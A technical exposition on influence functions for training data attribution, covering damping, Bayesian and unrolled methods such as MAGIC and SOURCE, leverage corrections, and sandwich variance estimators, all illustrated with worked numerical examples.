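With curvature 0.001, the example appears to lower the query when damping is weak and raise it when damping is stronger. The example's gradient is a hundred times smaller in the flatter direction than in the steeper one, but dividing by 0.001 makes the flatter direction dominate the score. With negative curvature, the formula gives an answer even without damping, but that answer describes how a saddle point moves, and training would move away from the saddle point. At λ = 0.1 all three rows nearly agree, because damping removes most of the flatter direction's contribution. The results in the table do not depend on whether the model is correct.

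No value of λ is right for every purpose. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping implies a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², centred on the fitted parameters. A damped score therefore estimates how the query would respond if retraining kept the parameters near their fitted values. Koh and Liang had reported that LiSSA gave more accurate scores than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that damped the two solvers differently.

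### Averaging over nearby parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by looking at many parameter settings around the fitted one. They define a probability distribution over settings,

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

which favours settings that have a low training loss and lie close to θ*. The constant γ controls how close. Giving example z a little extra weight ε multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−εL(z, θ)), apart from a constant that keeps the total at 1. Differentiating the query's average at ε = 0 gives the local Bayesian influence function:

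dE[f(θ)]/dε = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

If the query tends to be high in the settings where z has a high loss, the covariance is positive. Extra weight on z makes those settings less likely, so the query's average falls.

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start at θ* and take many small steps. Each step combines a move down the training loss, a pull back towards θ* and random noise. They record the losses of the training examples and the queries at these steps, then compute the covariance between them. This method doesn't require a matrix inverse, and θ* need not be a minimum. It works for any differentiable network and can include the attention weights that Grosse and colleagues held fixed.

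The sampling method still requires a choice equivalent to damping. When the distribution is roughly normal, the leading term of the covariance gives the ordinary damped influence score, with γ in place of λ. Kreer and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to choose γ. For their retraining test they multiplied the average training loss by 200 and set γ to 10,000, which to first order corresponds to a damping of 10,000/200 = 50. Koh and Liang used a damping of 0.01. Higher-order terms may also matter, since the sampling moves nearly two million parameters at once.

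That test used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues retrained it on 100 random subsets of the images for each setting and repeated the whole experiment five times. The Bayesian scores did slightly worse than EK-FAC on larger training sets, though within the margin of error, and slightly better on smaller ones. Both methods beat TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients, and EK-FAC was about five times faster. The accuracy figures are hard to compare with other studies because, according to the paper's appendix, the accuracy score ranks test images within each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS ranks retrained models for each query. A method could do well on this version partly by distinguishing hard images from easy ones.

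For language models, Kreer and colleagues compared only the methods' computing requirements. On the largest models they tried, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training texts for 18 queries. EK-FAC spent much of its time fitting curvature matrices, which could be reused for many queries. They didn't retrain the models, so the comparison doesn't show which scores were more accurate.

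### Training that stops early

In the example of ten data points with a mean of 5, the largest point is 14 and the other nine have a mean of 4. Suppose training stops when the estimate θ has reached only 3. Deleting the 14 and then training to the minimum raises θ to 4, so the deletion appears to raise the estimate. But training to the minimum on all ten points would have raised θ to 5, so the deletion really lowers the estimate by 1. The comparison with the stopped model mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of longer training. At θ = 3, the influence formula predicts a fall of (14 − 3)/10 = 1.1, which has the right sign.

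Bae and colleagues divide the difference between retraining a network without one example and its influence estimate into five parts.

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and retraining from the fitted parameters. With many minima, the two can end in different places.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
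3. The non-convergence gap comes from computing scores before training has reached a minimum, as in the example of the ten points.
4. The linearisation error comes from using a straight-line approximation to the response.
5. The solver error comes from applying the inverse only approximately.

They call the first three "gaps" because each separates the answers to two different questions, and neither answer need be mistaken. To define the question that influence scores do answer, they replace the training loss with a function that the stopped parameters θₛ already minimise. The result is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

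θ(ε) = argmin (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to deleting z. Dᵢ measures how far the network's output on example i has moved from its output at θₛ. It equals the loss at the new output, minus the loss at the old output, minus the change predicted by the slope at the old output. For squared error and the usual classification loss, minimising the first term of the objective is equivalent to training with the network's own predictions at θₛ as labels. The PBRF therefore describes removing an example while otherwise trying to preserve the network's existing predictions.

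In the ten-point example without damping, Dᵢ is ½(θ − 3)² for every point. Deleting the 14 lowers the PBRF from 3 to 1.78, a fall of 1.22. The influence formula gives a fall of 1.1, which is 10% too small, entirely because of linearisation. If training had reached 5, the PBRF would have fallen to 4, the same answer as retraining.

The PBRF also changes which curvature matrix is correct. At θₛ the slope of every Dᵢ with respect to the network's output is zero, so the part of the Hessian containing second derivatives of the outputs disappears, leaving the Gauss-Newton matrix whether or not the model is correctly specified. In the earlier model that predicted θ for one kind of input and θ² for the other, the Hessian was 3.5 and the Gauss-Newton matrix 2.5. The correct divisor is 3.5 for predicting the effect of retraining on the real labels, while 2.5 is exact for predicting the PBRF. Misspecification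 now contributes to the difference between the PBRF and the effect of retraining.

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained networks on several tasks, each time deleting one of 20 randomly chosen examples. The three gaps were larger than the linearisation and solver errors in every network. In a two-layer language model trained for ten epochs on newspaper text, the non-convergence gap was the largest. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the influence scores' correlation with the effects of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Twenty deletions give only a rough estimate of each correlation, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling.

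Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so a researcher who tunes the damping strength λ to make influence scores agree with the PBRF may be moving them further from the results of retraining.

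Bae and colleagues conclude that influence scores are accurate, but as estimates of something other than the effect of retraining without an example. That is reassuring for someone looking for mislabelled examples, who only needs to know which examples most affect the current network. It is less useful to a developer who plans to filter the data and train again, because the warm-start gap is then an error in the prediction.

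### Differentiating through the training run

Another way to handle unfinished training is to differentiate the training procedure itself, a method called unrolling. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, leaving an example out of one step shifts the parameters by η times its share of that step's gradient. Each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at that step. If the example takes part in every step and the curvature c along some direction stays constant, the shifts after T steps add up to the example's gradient times

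η[1 + (1 − ηc) + … + (1 − ηc)^(T−1)] = (1 − (1 − ηc)^T)/c

For 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 when the curvature is 1, about 95 when it is 0.001, and exactly 100 when it is zero. For the same curvatures, the undamped influence formula gives 1, 1,000 and infinity, and the damped formula with λ = 0.01 gives 0.99, 91 and 100. Stopping early therefore acts much like damping. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the same sum for a damped Hessian and shows that it approaches the damped inverse as T grows. Without damping, the sum grows without limit in a direction of negative curvature.

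Unrolling needs only smoothness, one of the four premises behind the influence formula. It doesn't require a minimum or an invertible Hessian, and it assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. But a direct implementation has to keep the parameters from every step in memory.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the storage with SOURCE, a method that divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each segment as coming from a fixed distribution. The sum for each segment then has a formula resembling the influence formula, and they compute this sum with EK-FAC. Their experiments needed only six saved copies of the model.

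SOURCE can also handle training in stages. If a model is trained on one dataset and then another, it may partly forget the first, so its final parameters do not minimize the loss on the two combined. The ordinary formula assumes they do, while SOURCE follows the effect of an early example through the later stage. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, particularly after unfinished or multi-stage training.

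MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced, computes the derivative through the whole run without dividing it into segments. They hold the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, a guide to an open-source library, describes three phases:

1. Train the model and save its state at each step.
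2. Compute the gradient of the query with respect to the final parameters.
3. Carry this gradient backwards through the saved steps, adding up each example's contribution.

One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one query, and these scores can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each pass takes about as much compute as the training run, so a hundred queries would take about as much as a hundred runs.

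Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random samples of 1% of the training data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of this advantage arises because MAGIC estimates the response of one particular training run, whereas the older methods estimate an average over many runs. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, which the LDS does not measure because it is a rank correlation.

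Such accuracy depends on how the model is trained. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, though small changes can often make them so. Without smoothness, even a derivative that is exact for infinitesimal changes in weight can be useless for predicting the effect of removing an example.

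Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found a limit to how many training steps MAGIC can trace back through. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. When they carried the gradient back through all 30,518 steps of the smaller model's training, it grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At 0.45% per step, the gradient grows by a factor of only 1.6 over 100 steps but roughly 10⁵⁹ over the whole run, which is more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite. Capping the gradient on its way back made them finite, but the LDS was only about 0.2. That estimate came from models retrained on 12 subsets for each of two seeds, and it did not differ significantly from zero.

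The scores were accurate over short stretches of training. In four windows of 100 steps from the larger model's training, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99, while comparing gradients at a single saved state gave almost zero. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when Lee and colleagues lengthened the window to 400 steps, and to 0.08 when they cut the batch from 512 rows to 64. They varied the two together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Strengthening the optimiser's own damping did not make the scores accurate over the full run either, and it prevented the model from learning the arithmetic at all.

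These short windows also limit the scores to data used within the window and to that data's effect at the window's end, so the scores cannot trace a finished model's behaviour to a text from early in training.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined how the learning rate and the optimiser affect related methods, but did not test MAGIC. They estimated the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. They trained every network with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients, whereas earlier methods had assumed plain gradient descent. The table gives the rank correlations between the true effects and the estimates from the old formula and from their corrected one.

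| Model | Learning rate | Corrected formula | Plain gradient descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small convolutional network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The corrected formula did better in every case, but it could still do poorly at a high learning rate. Larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation holds, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. For examples used near the end of training, the small networks' correlations were nearly perfect at every learning rate.

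In their implementation of the older formula, Deng and colleagues call the curvature matrix at each step a Gauss-Newton approximation, but it is the empirical Fisher. Some of the formula's error could therefore come from misspecification, and some from using this matrix before training has reached a minimum.

### As many parameters as examples

Even with a fully trained mean, the influence formula underestimated the effect of deleting the 14 because it divides the residual by the original ten points instead of the nine that remain. In least squares, the leverage correction in TRAK's full formula removes this error by dividing each influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage.

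Leverages add up to the number of parameters d, so with n examples they average d/n. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, a typical influence estimate is about 1% too small. With 500 parameters, it is about half the true effect. Without a penalty on the parameters, every leverage generally reaches 1 when there are at least as many parameters as examples, and the correction becomes undefined.

The error can also change rankings. Suppose one example has a score of 4 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has a score of 3 and a leverage of 0.5. After correction the scores are 4.4 and 6.

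Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend this correction to other models. For each example, they recompute the inverse Hessian without that example's contribution, then add the corrected scores to predict the effect of removing a group. In logistic regression, the correction again divides each score by 1 − h, where the leverage h also depends on the predicted probability, so it takes almost no extra time.

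Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence scores on logistic regressions that classified images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. One regression had 2,048 parameters and only 1,800 images. Ordinary influence scores typically underestimated the effects of removal, whereas rescaled scores were close to the results of refitting. The two kinds of score agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when there was a strong penalty on large weights. In another test, they added a mislabelled image to the training set. Ordinary scores underestimated its effect on the model's prediction for that image, so a search for poisoned data using those scores could have missed it.

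Adding up corrected scores still ignores interactions between the removed examples. If two identical examples in a least-squares model each have a leverage of 0.4, removing both has five times the effect that ordinary scores predict, but rescaling raises the prediction by a factor of only 1.67. The accuracy theorem for rescaled scores therefore assumes that different examples overlap little, an assumption that copied web pages would violate.

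A Newton step handles such groups by inverting the Hessian of the remaining data, which must be done again for every group. The result is exact for squared error. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) analyses how the error grows for other convex losses. Earlier guarantees required the loss to have some minimum curvature everywhere, but this paper's guarantee requires it only near the result of the Newton step, where the loss must also be smooth enough.

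They work out the rates for logistic regression with independent, normally distributed inputs. Both the number of parameters d and the number of removed examples k must be much smaller than √n. For k examples chosen at random, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the distances between the estimated parameters are

Newton step to retrained model: kd/n²

Newton step to influence estimate: (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n²

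When d is much larger than k, the second distance is about √(d/k) times the first. With d = 400 parameters and k = 4 removed examples, this factor is 10, so nearly all of the influence estimate's error comes from keeping the old Hessian. Removing k random examples moves the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n. Dividing the error by this distance gives a relative error of about (k + d)/n for influence scores, which is close to the average leverage when a single example is removed.

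The theorem requires the parameters that minimise the expected loss to be of moderate size, but it does not require the labels to follow the logistic model. Misspecification may change the constants, but the rates stay the same. The analysis does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Even in the convex case, these exact rates do not apply when d approaches n.

### Separating these errors from misspecification

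An experimenter can construct a comparison in which the model is correctly specified. After training a network on real data, they keep the inputs and replace each label with one drawn from the network's own predictions. For a language model, the new label at each position is a token drawn given the real preceding text. The model family now contains a network that predicts the labels with the right probabilities. The experimenter then trains the same architecture on the new labels, computes influence scores and checks them by retraining. Any errors in these scores must have a cause other than misspecification.

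In the example with two groups of 100 points, the simulated data would have variance 1 in both groups, so the empirical Fisher would be close to the Hessian and the reversed ranking would disappear. The formula would still underestimate the effect of a deletion by 1%, because each point's leverage would still be 1/100.

The comparison is fair only if the two experiments are alike in other respects. Simulated labels may be easier or harder to fit than real ones, which would change the curvature and how close training comes to a minimum. The experimenter should check the size of the average gradient in both experiments. The average gradient is zero at a minimum, even in a badly misspecified model, so a large one is evidence of unfinished training. To remove the effect of extra training, which distorted the comparison at θ = 3, the experimenter can continue the original run for as long as the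 retraining lasts and compare the resulting model with the retrained one.

An experimenter can test for flat curvature by changing λ while keeping the matrix fixed. If scores change sign between plausible values of λ, they depend on the choice of damping. To test the empirical Fisher, the experimenter can keep λ fixed and change only the labels used to build the matrix. Changing both at once can mislead, because heavy damping also hid the reversed ranking in the two-group example.

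Errors from large parameter counts shrink as data is added without enlarging the model. With 10,000 points in each group instead of 100, each point's leverage falls to 1/10,000, and the influence formula is almost exact for a single deletion. The empirical Fisher still predicts only about a ninth of the true effect for a point in the noisier group.

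## Robust variance estimators built from influence scores

Influence scores can also estimate how much a query would vary from one training set to another. Drawing a new training set from the same source replaces some examples with others, which changes many examples' weights at once. The scores predict the effect of each change. The sandwich estimator is the standard way to combine the scores, and it is valid in large samples even if the model is misspecified.

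### From scores to a variance

The fitted parameters θ* minimise the average loss J on N training examples, so the gradient of J vanishes there. Expanding that gradient to first order around the pseudo-true parameter θ₀ gives

0 = ∇J(θ*) ≈ ∇J(θ₀) + H(θ* − θ₀)

and solving for the error in the fitted parameters gives

θ* − θ₀ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ u(zᵢ), where u(z) = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀)

The vector u(z) is the parameter shift from the influence formula. The error in the fitted parameters is therefore approximately the average of the shifts from all N examples. The gradients have mean zero and covariance G at θ₀, so each shift has mean zero and covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹. Averaging N independent shifts divides this covariance by N:

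Var(θ*) ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N

The estimator is called a "sandwich" because G sits between two inverse Hessians. For a query f, the variance is ∇fᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹∇f/N. The derivation requires a smooth loss, independent examples and a large sample, but not a correct model. If the model is correct, then H = G (the information equality), and the sandwich reduces to the textbook formula, H⁻¹/N.

In practice G is unknown, and the empirical Fisher estimates it by averaging the outer products of the training gradients at θ*. Substituting this average gives

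(1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹ [(1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) ∇L(zᵢ, θ*)ᵀ] H⁻¹∇f = (1/N²) Σᵢ I(zᵢ)²

because each ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ*) is minus the influence score of zᵢ, and squaring removes the sign. The empirical Fisher is the right matrix for the middle of the sandwich, although it can be badly wrong as a substitute for the Hessian.

The sum of squared scores on the right is the infinitesimal jackknife, which Jaeckel introduced in 1972. The older jackknife refits the model without each example in turn, and the infinitesimal version replaces the refits with derivatives. Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker (2022), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models*, explain it geometrically. A fitted quantity is a surface over all weightings of the examples. The method replaces this surface with its tangent plane and computes the variance of the plane's height under random weights.

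The average squared change in the query across the leave-one-out models is N times smaller than the sampling variance, because deleting one example changes the query by only about I(z)/N. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, give normal approximations for models refitted without one example and for models refitted on a bootstrap sample, which redraws the whole training set with replacement. The two covariances differ by exactly a factor of N.

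The variance estimate squares the scores, which enlarges any error in them. In the model that predicted θ for one kind of input and θ² for another, H was 3.5 and G was 6.5, so the sandwich variance is 6.5/3.5², or 0.53, divided by N. Gauss-Newton scores, which were 40% too large, nearly double the variance to 1.04/N. Empirical Fisher scores, which were 46% too small, reduce it from 0.53/N to 0.15/N. The empirical Fisher replaces both Hessians with G, so the sandwich becomes G⁻¹GG⁻¹ = G⁻¹ and the variance estimate is no longer robust.

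### The two groups again

In the example with two groups of 100 points, the second group's true variance is 9 instead of the assumed 1, so H is diag(0.5, 0.5) and G is diag(0.5, 4.5). If the query is the sum of the two fitted means, its true variance is 1/100 + 9/100 = 0.10. A point with residual r has a score of 2r, so the squared scores average 4 in the first group and 36 in the second. Across all 200 points they add up to 4,000, and dividing by 200² gives 0.10.

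| Estimator | Variance of μ₁ | Variance of μ₂ | Variance of the sum | How often a "95%" interval for the sum is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Sandwich | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Inverse empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 49% |

The inverse Hessian does not reflect the extra noise in the second group. The inverse empirical Fisher gives a smaller variance when the group is noisier, although the variance should be larger. Using it as a variance estimate assumes that large gradients mean the data determine the parameter well, which is true only if the model is correct.

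Damping also lowers the sandwich variance. Adding λ = 0.1 to the Hessian multiplies every score by 0.5/0.6 and reduces the variance estimate from 0.10 to 0.069. The lower value would be right if training had included the matching penalty, because a penalised parameter estimate varies less. If the damping was added only to stabilise the calculation, the variance estimate is too small.

### What the sandwich corrects

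The sandwich corrects the estimated spread of θ* around θ₀, but it does not move θ₀ closer to the quantity a researcher wanted to estimate. If one shared mean is fitted to two equally common groups with means 0 and 10, the pseudo-true parameter is 5, which describes neither group. With 200 randomly drawn points and a variance of 1 within each group, the ordinary standard error is 0.07, while the sandwich gives 0.36, which correctly reflects how much the fitted mean would vary across new samples. The resulting 95% interval of roughly 4.3 to 5.7 is valid only for the pseudo-true mean of 5.

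The sandwich also leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In the example with separate means, the confidence interval for μ₂ is right, but the model still uses a standard deviation of 1 for new points in the second group, when the true value is 3. Its 95% prediction interval extends about 2 units either way, so it contains only about half of the new points.

Unequal noise changes the spread of least-squares coefficients but not the values they estimate. In logistic regression and other nonlinear models, noise that the model misrepresents can also bias the coefficients. Robust standard errors may still measure the spread accurately in these models, but they don't correct the bias.

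### Small samples and high leverage

The plain sandwich estimator tends to underestimate the variance because it uses residuals from the same data the model was fitted to. Fitting moves the model's prediction for each example towards the observed value, and moves it further when the example has higher leverage. In least squares with equal noise variance σ², the residual of an example with leverage h has variance σ²(1 − h).

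Statisticians use four versions of the estimator, HC0 to HC3. HC stands for heteroskedasticity-consistent, which means valid when the noise varies between data points. HC0 is the plain sandwich. HC1 multiplies it by N/(N − d), where d is the number of parameters. HC2 divides each squared residual by 1 − h, and HC3 divides it by (1 − h)².

The choice matters most when a few examples have high leverage. Suppose the first group has 195 points and the second, noisier group has 5. Each point in the small group has a leverage of 0.2, and each point in the large group has a leverage of about 0.005. For the sum of the two means, the estimators have the following averages over repeated samples.

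| Estimator | Average estimate (true variance 1.81) |
|---|---|
| Inverse Hessian | 0.21 |
| HC0 | 1.45 |
| HC1 | 1.46 |
| HC2 | 1.81 |
| HC3 | 2.26 |

HC1 barely helps because it spreads the correction evenly over all 200 points, when almost all of it is needed for 5. HC2 is exact in this example because the noise is equal within each group, but it need not be exact in general. HC3 is too large on average, but Long and Ervin (2000) recommended it for small samples, where tests based on it come closest to their intended error rates. A variance estimated from five residuals is often far too low by chance, and HC3's upward bias gives some protection against this.

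HC3 divides each residual by 1 − h, the leverage correction that makes influence estimates exact in least squares, so it sums the squares of the exact effects of deletion. Squaring and summing Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled scores gives a similar variance estimate for logistic regression.

### Dependent tokens

The derivation divides by N because the shifts from different examples are independent. Tokens in the same document are not, so treating each token as an example can make the variance much too small. Using whole documents as the unit of data solves this problem too. For variances the remedy is called clustering, and it adds up the scores within each document before squaring:

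Var(f) ≈ (1/N²) Σ over documents (Σ over tokens in the document I(z))²

Here N is the number of tokens. In the earlier example of a chemistry paper with 1,000 tokens, the token gradients shared a mean of 0.1, and the square of their sum averaged 11,000, while the sum of their squares was about 1,010. If the token gradients in each document shared a mean of this size, positive in half the documents and negative in the other half, clustering would multiply the variance by about 11 and the standard error by about 3.3. Each document would then provide as much information about this parameter as about 92 independent tokens.

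Documents that copy one another are also dependent, and an analyst can put near-duplicates in the same cluster. But as clusters get larger, there are fewer of them, and with only a few, the variance estimate is unreliable and usually too small. If the whole corpus is one cluster, the estimate is exactly zero, because the scores of all training examples sum to zero at the minimum of the training loss.

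### A gap between the standard errors as a warning

King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, object to using the sandwich estimator as a routine repair. If the robust and ordinary standard errors differ, the model is probably misspecified, and the same misspecification may have biased the coefficients. They argue that researchers should find and fix the misspecification instead of just reporting the robust standard error. Freedman had objected that robust standard errors may measure uncertainty about a parameter nobody needs, whereas King and Roberts find the difference between the robust and ordinary standard errors useful as a diagnostic.

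When the two groups share one true mean, modeling their variances correctly also improves the estimate of that mean. For the plain average of all 200 points, the ordinary formula gives a variance of 0.005, while the sandwich estimator gives the correct value of 0.025. The estimate from a model with the right variances would have a variance of 0.009. A researcher who took the gap between the first two values as a warning could have corrected the model and obtained this more precise estimate.

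A small gap between the sandwich and inverse-Hessian variances is weaker evidence that the model is right than a large gap is that it is wrong. The comparison only detects misspecification that affects the chosen query, and errors from different parts of the data can cancel. For example, if the true variances of two groups with separate means were 0.5 and 1.5, both estimators would give 0.02 for the sum of the means. For μ₂ alone, the sandwich would give 0.015 and the inverse Hessian 0.01.

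Nobody can fully repair a language model's misspecification, but comparing two sums of squared scores can help locate it. A researcher could compute one sum with the actual labels and the other with labels drawn from the model, then break both down by source of text. In the two-group example, each group contributes 0.01 with simulated labels. With the actual labels, the first group still contributes 0.01, but the second contributes 0.09. The excess comes entirely from the second group, where the model has the variance wrong.

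### Does the estimated variance match the real one?

The direct way to test a variance estimate is to draw many training sets, refit the model on each and measure how much the predictions vary. Ghosal and colleagues did this with 200 simulated training sets, each with 1,000 points and six input variables, and made predictions at 100 query points. For each method, they counted how often a 95% interval contained the average prediction over the 200 fits. This tests the variance estimate separately from the model's bias. For some models, they also report how often the intervals contained the true response, which a biased model's intervals can miss even when the variance estimate is right.

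Their neural networks had one hidden layer with 1 to 20 units. They trained each network on the whole training set at every step, for long enough to reach a local minimum. When the Hessian was close to singular, they added 0.001 to its diagonal. With smooth sigmoid units, the intervals were reliable only for very small networks. As the number of units grew, the intervals became too narrow when the true function was linear or constant. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to hidden units whose outputs were stuck near 0 or 1, which made the Hessian hard to invert. ReLU networks did well on those two functions but poorly on a more complicated one, possibly because ReLU is not smooth.

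The largest of these networks had only 161 parameters. Its average leverage would be about 0.16, so by the least-squares calculation the plain estimator would be about 16% too small even with a well-behaved Hessian. Random starting weights added another source of variation, because different starts sometimes led to different minima. The infinitesimal jackknife misses this variation because it only covers variation due to the training data.

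The method worked much better for ensembles, which average the predictions of many models trained on random subsamples. An example's score in an ensemble is proportional to the covariance, across models, between the number of times a model's subsample includes the example and that model's prediction. This calculation doesn't need a Hessian or a smooth loss. With 1,000 models, each trained on 200 points using the decision-tree method XGBoost, the intervals had very good coverage.

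These scores are noisy, however, because each is estimated from a finite number of models, and squaring them biases the variance estimate upward. Errors with a standard deviation of s add about s²/N to the estimate. If the scores in the two-group example had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.12. Ghosal and colleagues estimate this excess for random forests and subtract it.

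The same scores can also show whether the predictions of two models trained on the same data differ by more than chance. The covariance between the predictions is the sum of the products of the two models' scores, divided by N². The variance of the difference is therefore the sum of the squared differences between the scores, divided by N². This works even when one model is a linear regression and the other a random forest. Treating the predictions as independent would usually overstate the uncertainty, because an unusual example often moves both in the same direction.

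### Comparisons on image classifiers

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019) compared the inverse Hessian, the inverse empirical Fisher and the sandwich on larger networks. They trained a convolutional network with 93,322 parameters on handwritten digits and one with 122,570 parameters on CIFAR-10 photographs. To estimate the uncertainty of a predicted probability, they combined each covariance matrix with the gradient of that probability. They computed the 1,500 largest eigenvalues for the first network and the 2,500 largest for the second, and assumed that the rest were close to 0.01, the strength of the penalty on large weights.

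The three estimators gave almost proportional standard deviations, so the choice among them hardly affected how images ranked by uncertainty. When Nilsen and colleagues regressed the standard deviations from one estimator on those from another across the test images, the squared correlations were at least 0.995. On the digits, the standard deviations from the inverse empirical Fisher were about 22% larger than those from the inverse Hessian, and those from the sandwich were about 8% smaller. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations from the inverse empirical Fisher and the sandwich were about 7% and 1% larger, respectively, than those from the inverse Hessian.

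This agreement is weak evidence that H and G are close in neural networks, because Nilsen and colleagues add the penalty strength λ to both matrices. They add it to G so that G equals the penalised Hessian when the model is correct. The classical sandwich leaves λ out of the middle matrix, because the penalty is the same for every training set and adds nothing to the variation between samples. Suppose that along some direction the data contribute 0.01 to the curvature and 0.005 to the gradient variance, and λ = 0.01. Before dividing by N, the inverse Hessian is 50, the inverse empirical Fisher is 67, their sandwich is 38 and the classical sandwich is 12.5.

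In directions where the data contribute almost nothing, the added λ makes all three estimators equal 1/λ. This probably explains only part of the agreement, since Nilsen and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty for ordinary test images came from directions with large eigenvalues. They did not retrain the networks on new samples, so the results do not show whether any of the three variances was the right size. Instead, they checked that the images with the highest uncertainty looked hard to classify and that wrong predictions were more uncertain on average.

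Lu and colleagues found a clearer difference between the estimators. They trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and used each covariance matrix to represent uncertainty about the last layer's parameters. They tested whether the resulting predictions could distinguish digits from images of letters, which were not in the training data. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, was 96.9% with the inverse Hessian, 96.1% with the inverse empirical Fisher and 93.4% with the sandwich. The three performed almost equally well on the digits alone.

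These results do not show that the sandwich gave the wrong sampling variance. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different task from predicting how a model would vary between training sets. Lu and colleagues also tuned the overall scale of the uncertainty on held-out data, so only the relative uncertainty in different directions mattered. An ensemble of 500 networks, each retrained after leaving out 500 examples, did better than the sandwich at recognising unfamiliar inputs, reaching 96.6%, though retraining could change every layer of the network.

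### When the network fits its training data almost perfectly

As a network fits its training labels more closely, the loss gradients on the training examples shrink and the measured G approaches zero. The sandwich estimator can then give a variance near zero for a model that would change greatly if retrained on new data.

This happens in the version of the two-group model that memorises its data by giving each point its own mean. Suppose the query is the average fitted mean in the first group plus the average in the second. Its true variance is still 0.10, but every residual is zero, so the sandwich, which was exactly right for the model with two means, gives a variance of zero. The inverse Hessian still gives 0.02, which is closer to the true value. The HC2 and HC3 corrections cannot help because every leverage is 1, so both require dividing zero by zero.

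With a classification loss, the curvature shrinks too. If a model with one logit gives the actual label a probability of 1 − ε, the squared gradient is ε² and the curvature is ε(1 − ε). Suppose ε is 0.001 and, in some direction, the gradients of different examples have random signs and average to zero. Before dividing by N, the sandwich is about 1, the inverse Hessian about 1,000 and the inverse empirical Fisher about 1,000,000. Damping the Hessian with λ = 0.01 reduces the sandwich to 0.008 and the inverse Hessian to 91. These two estimates then differ by a factor of about 11,000, and both depend largely on the choice of damping.

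In such a direction, the two estimators can measure different things. A parameter that the data hardly affect stays near its starting value or the value favoured by the penalty, whichever training set is used. Its sampling variance is small, even though the data do little to determine its value. The inverse Hessian is large there, which reflects this lack of information. That may be why the sandwich was worst at recognising letters, since Lu and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images activate directions with little curvature. A small sandwich variance therefore does not mean that the data support the prediction.

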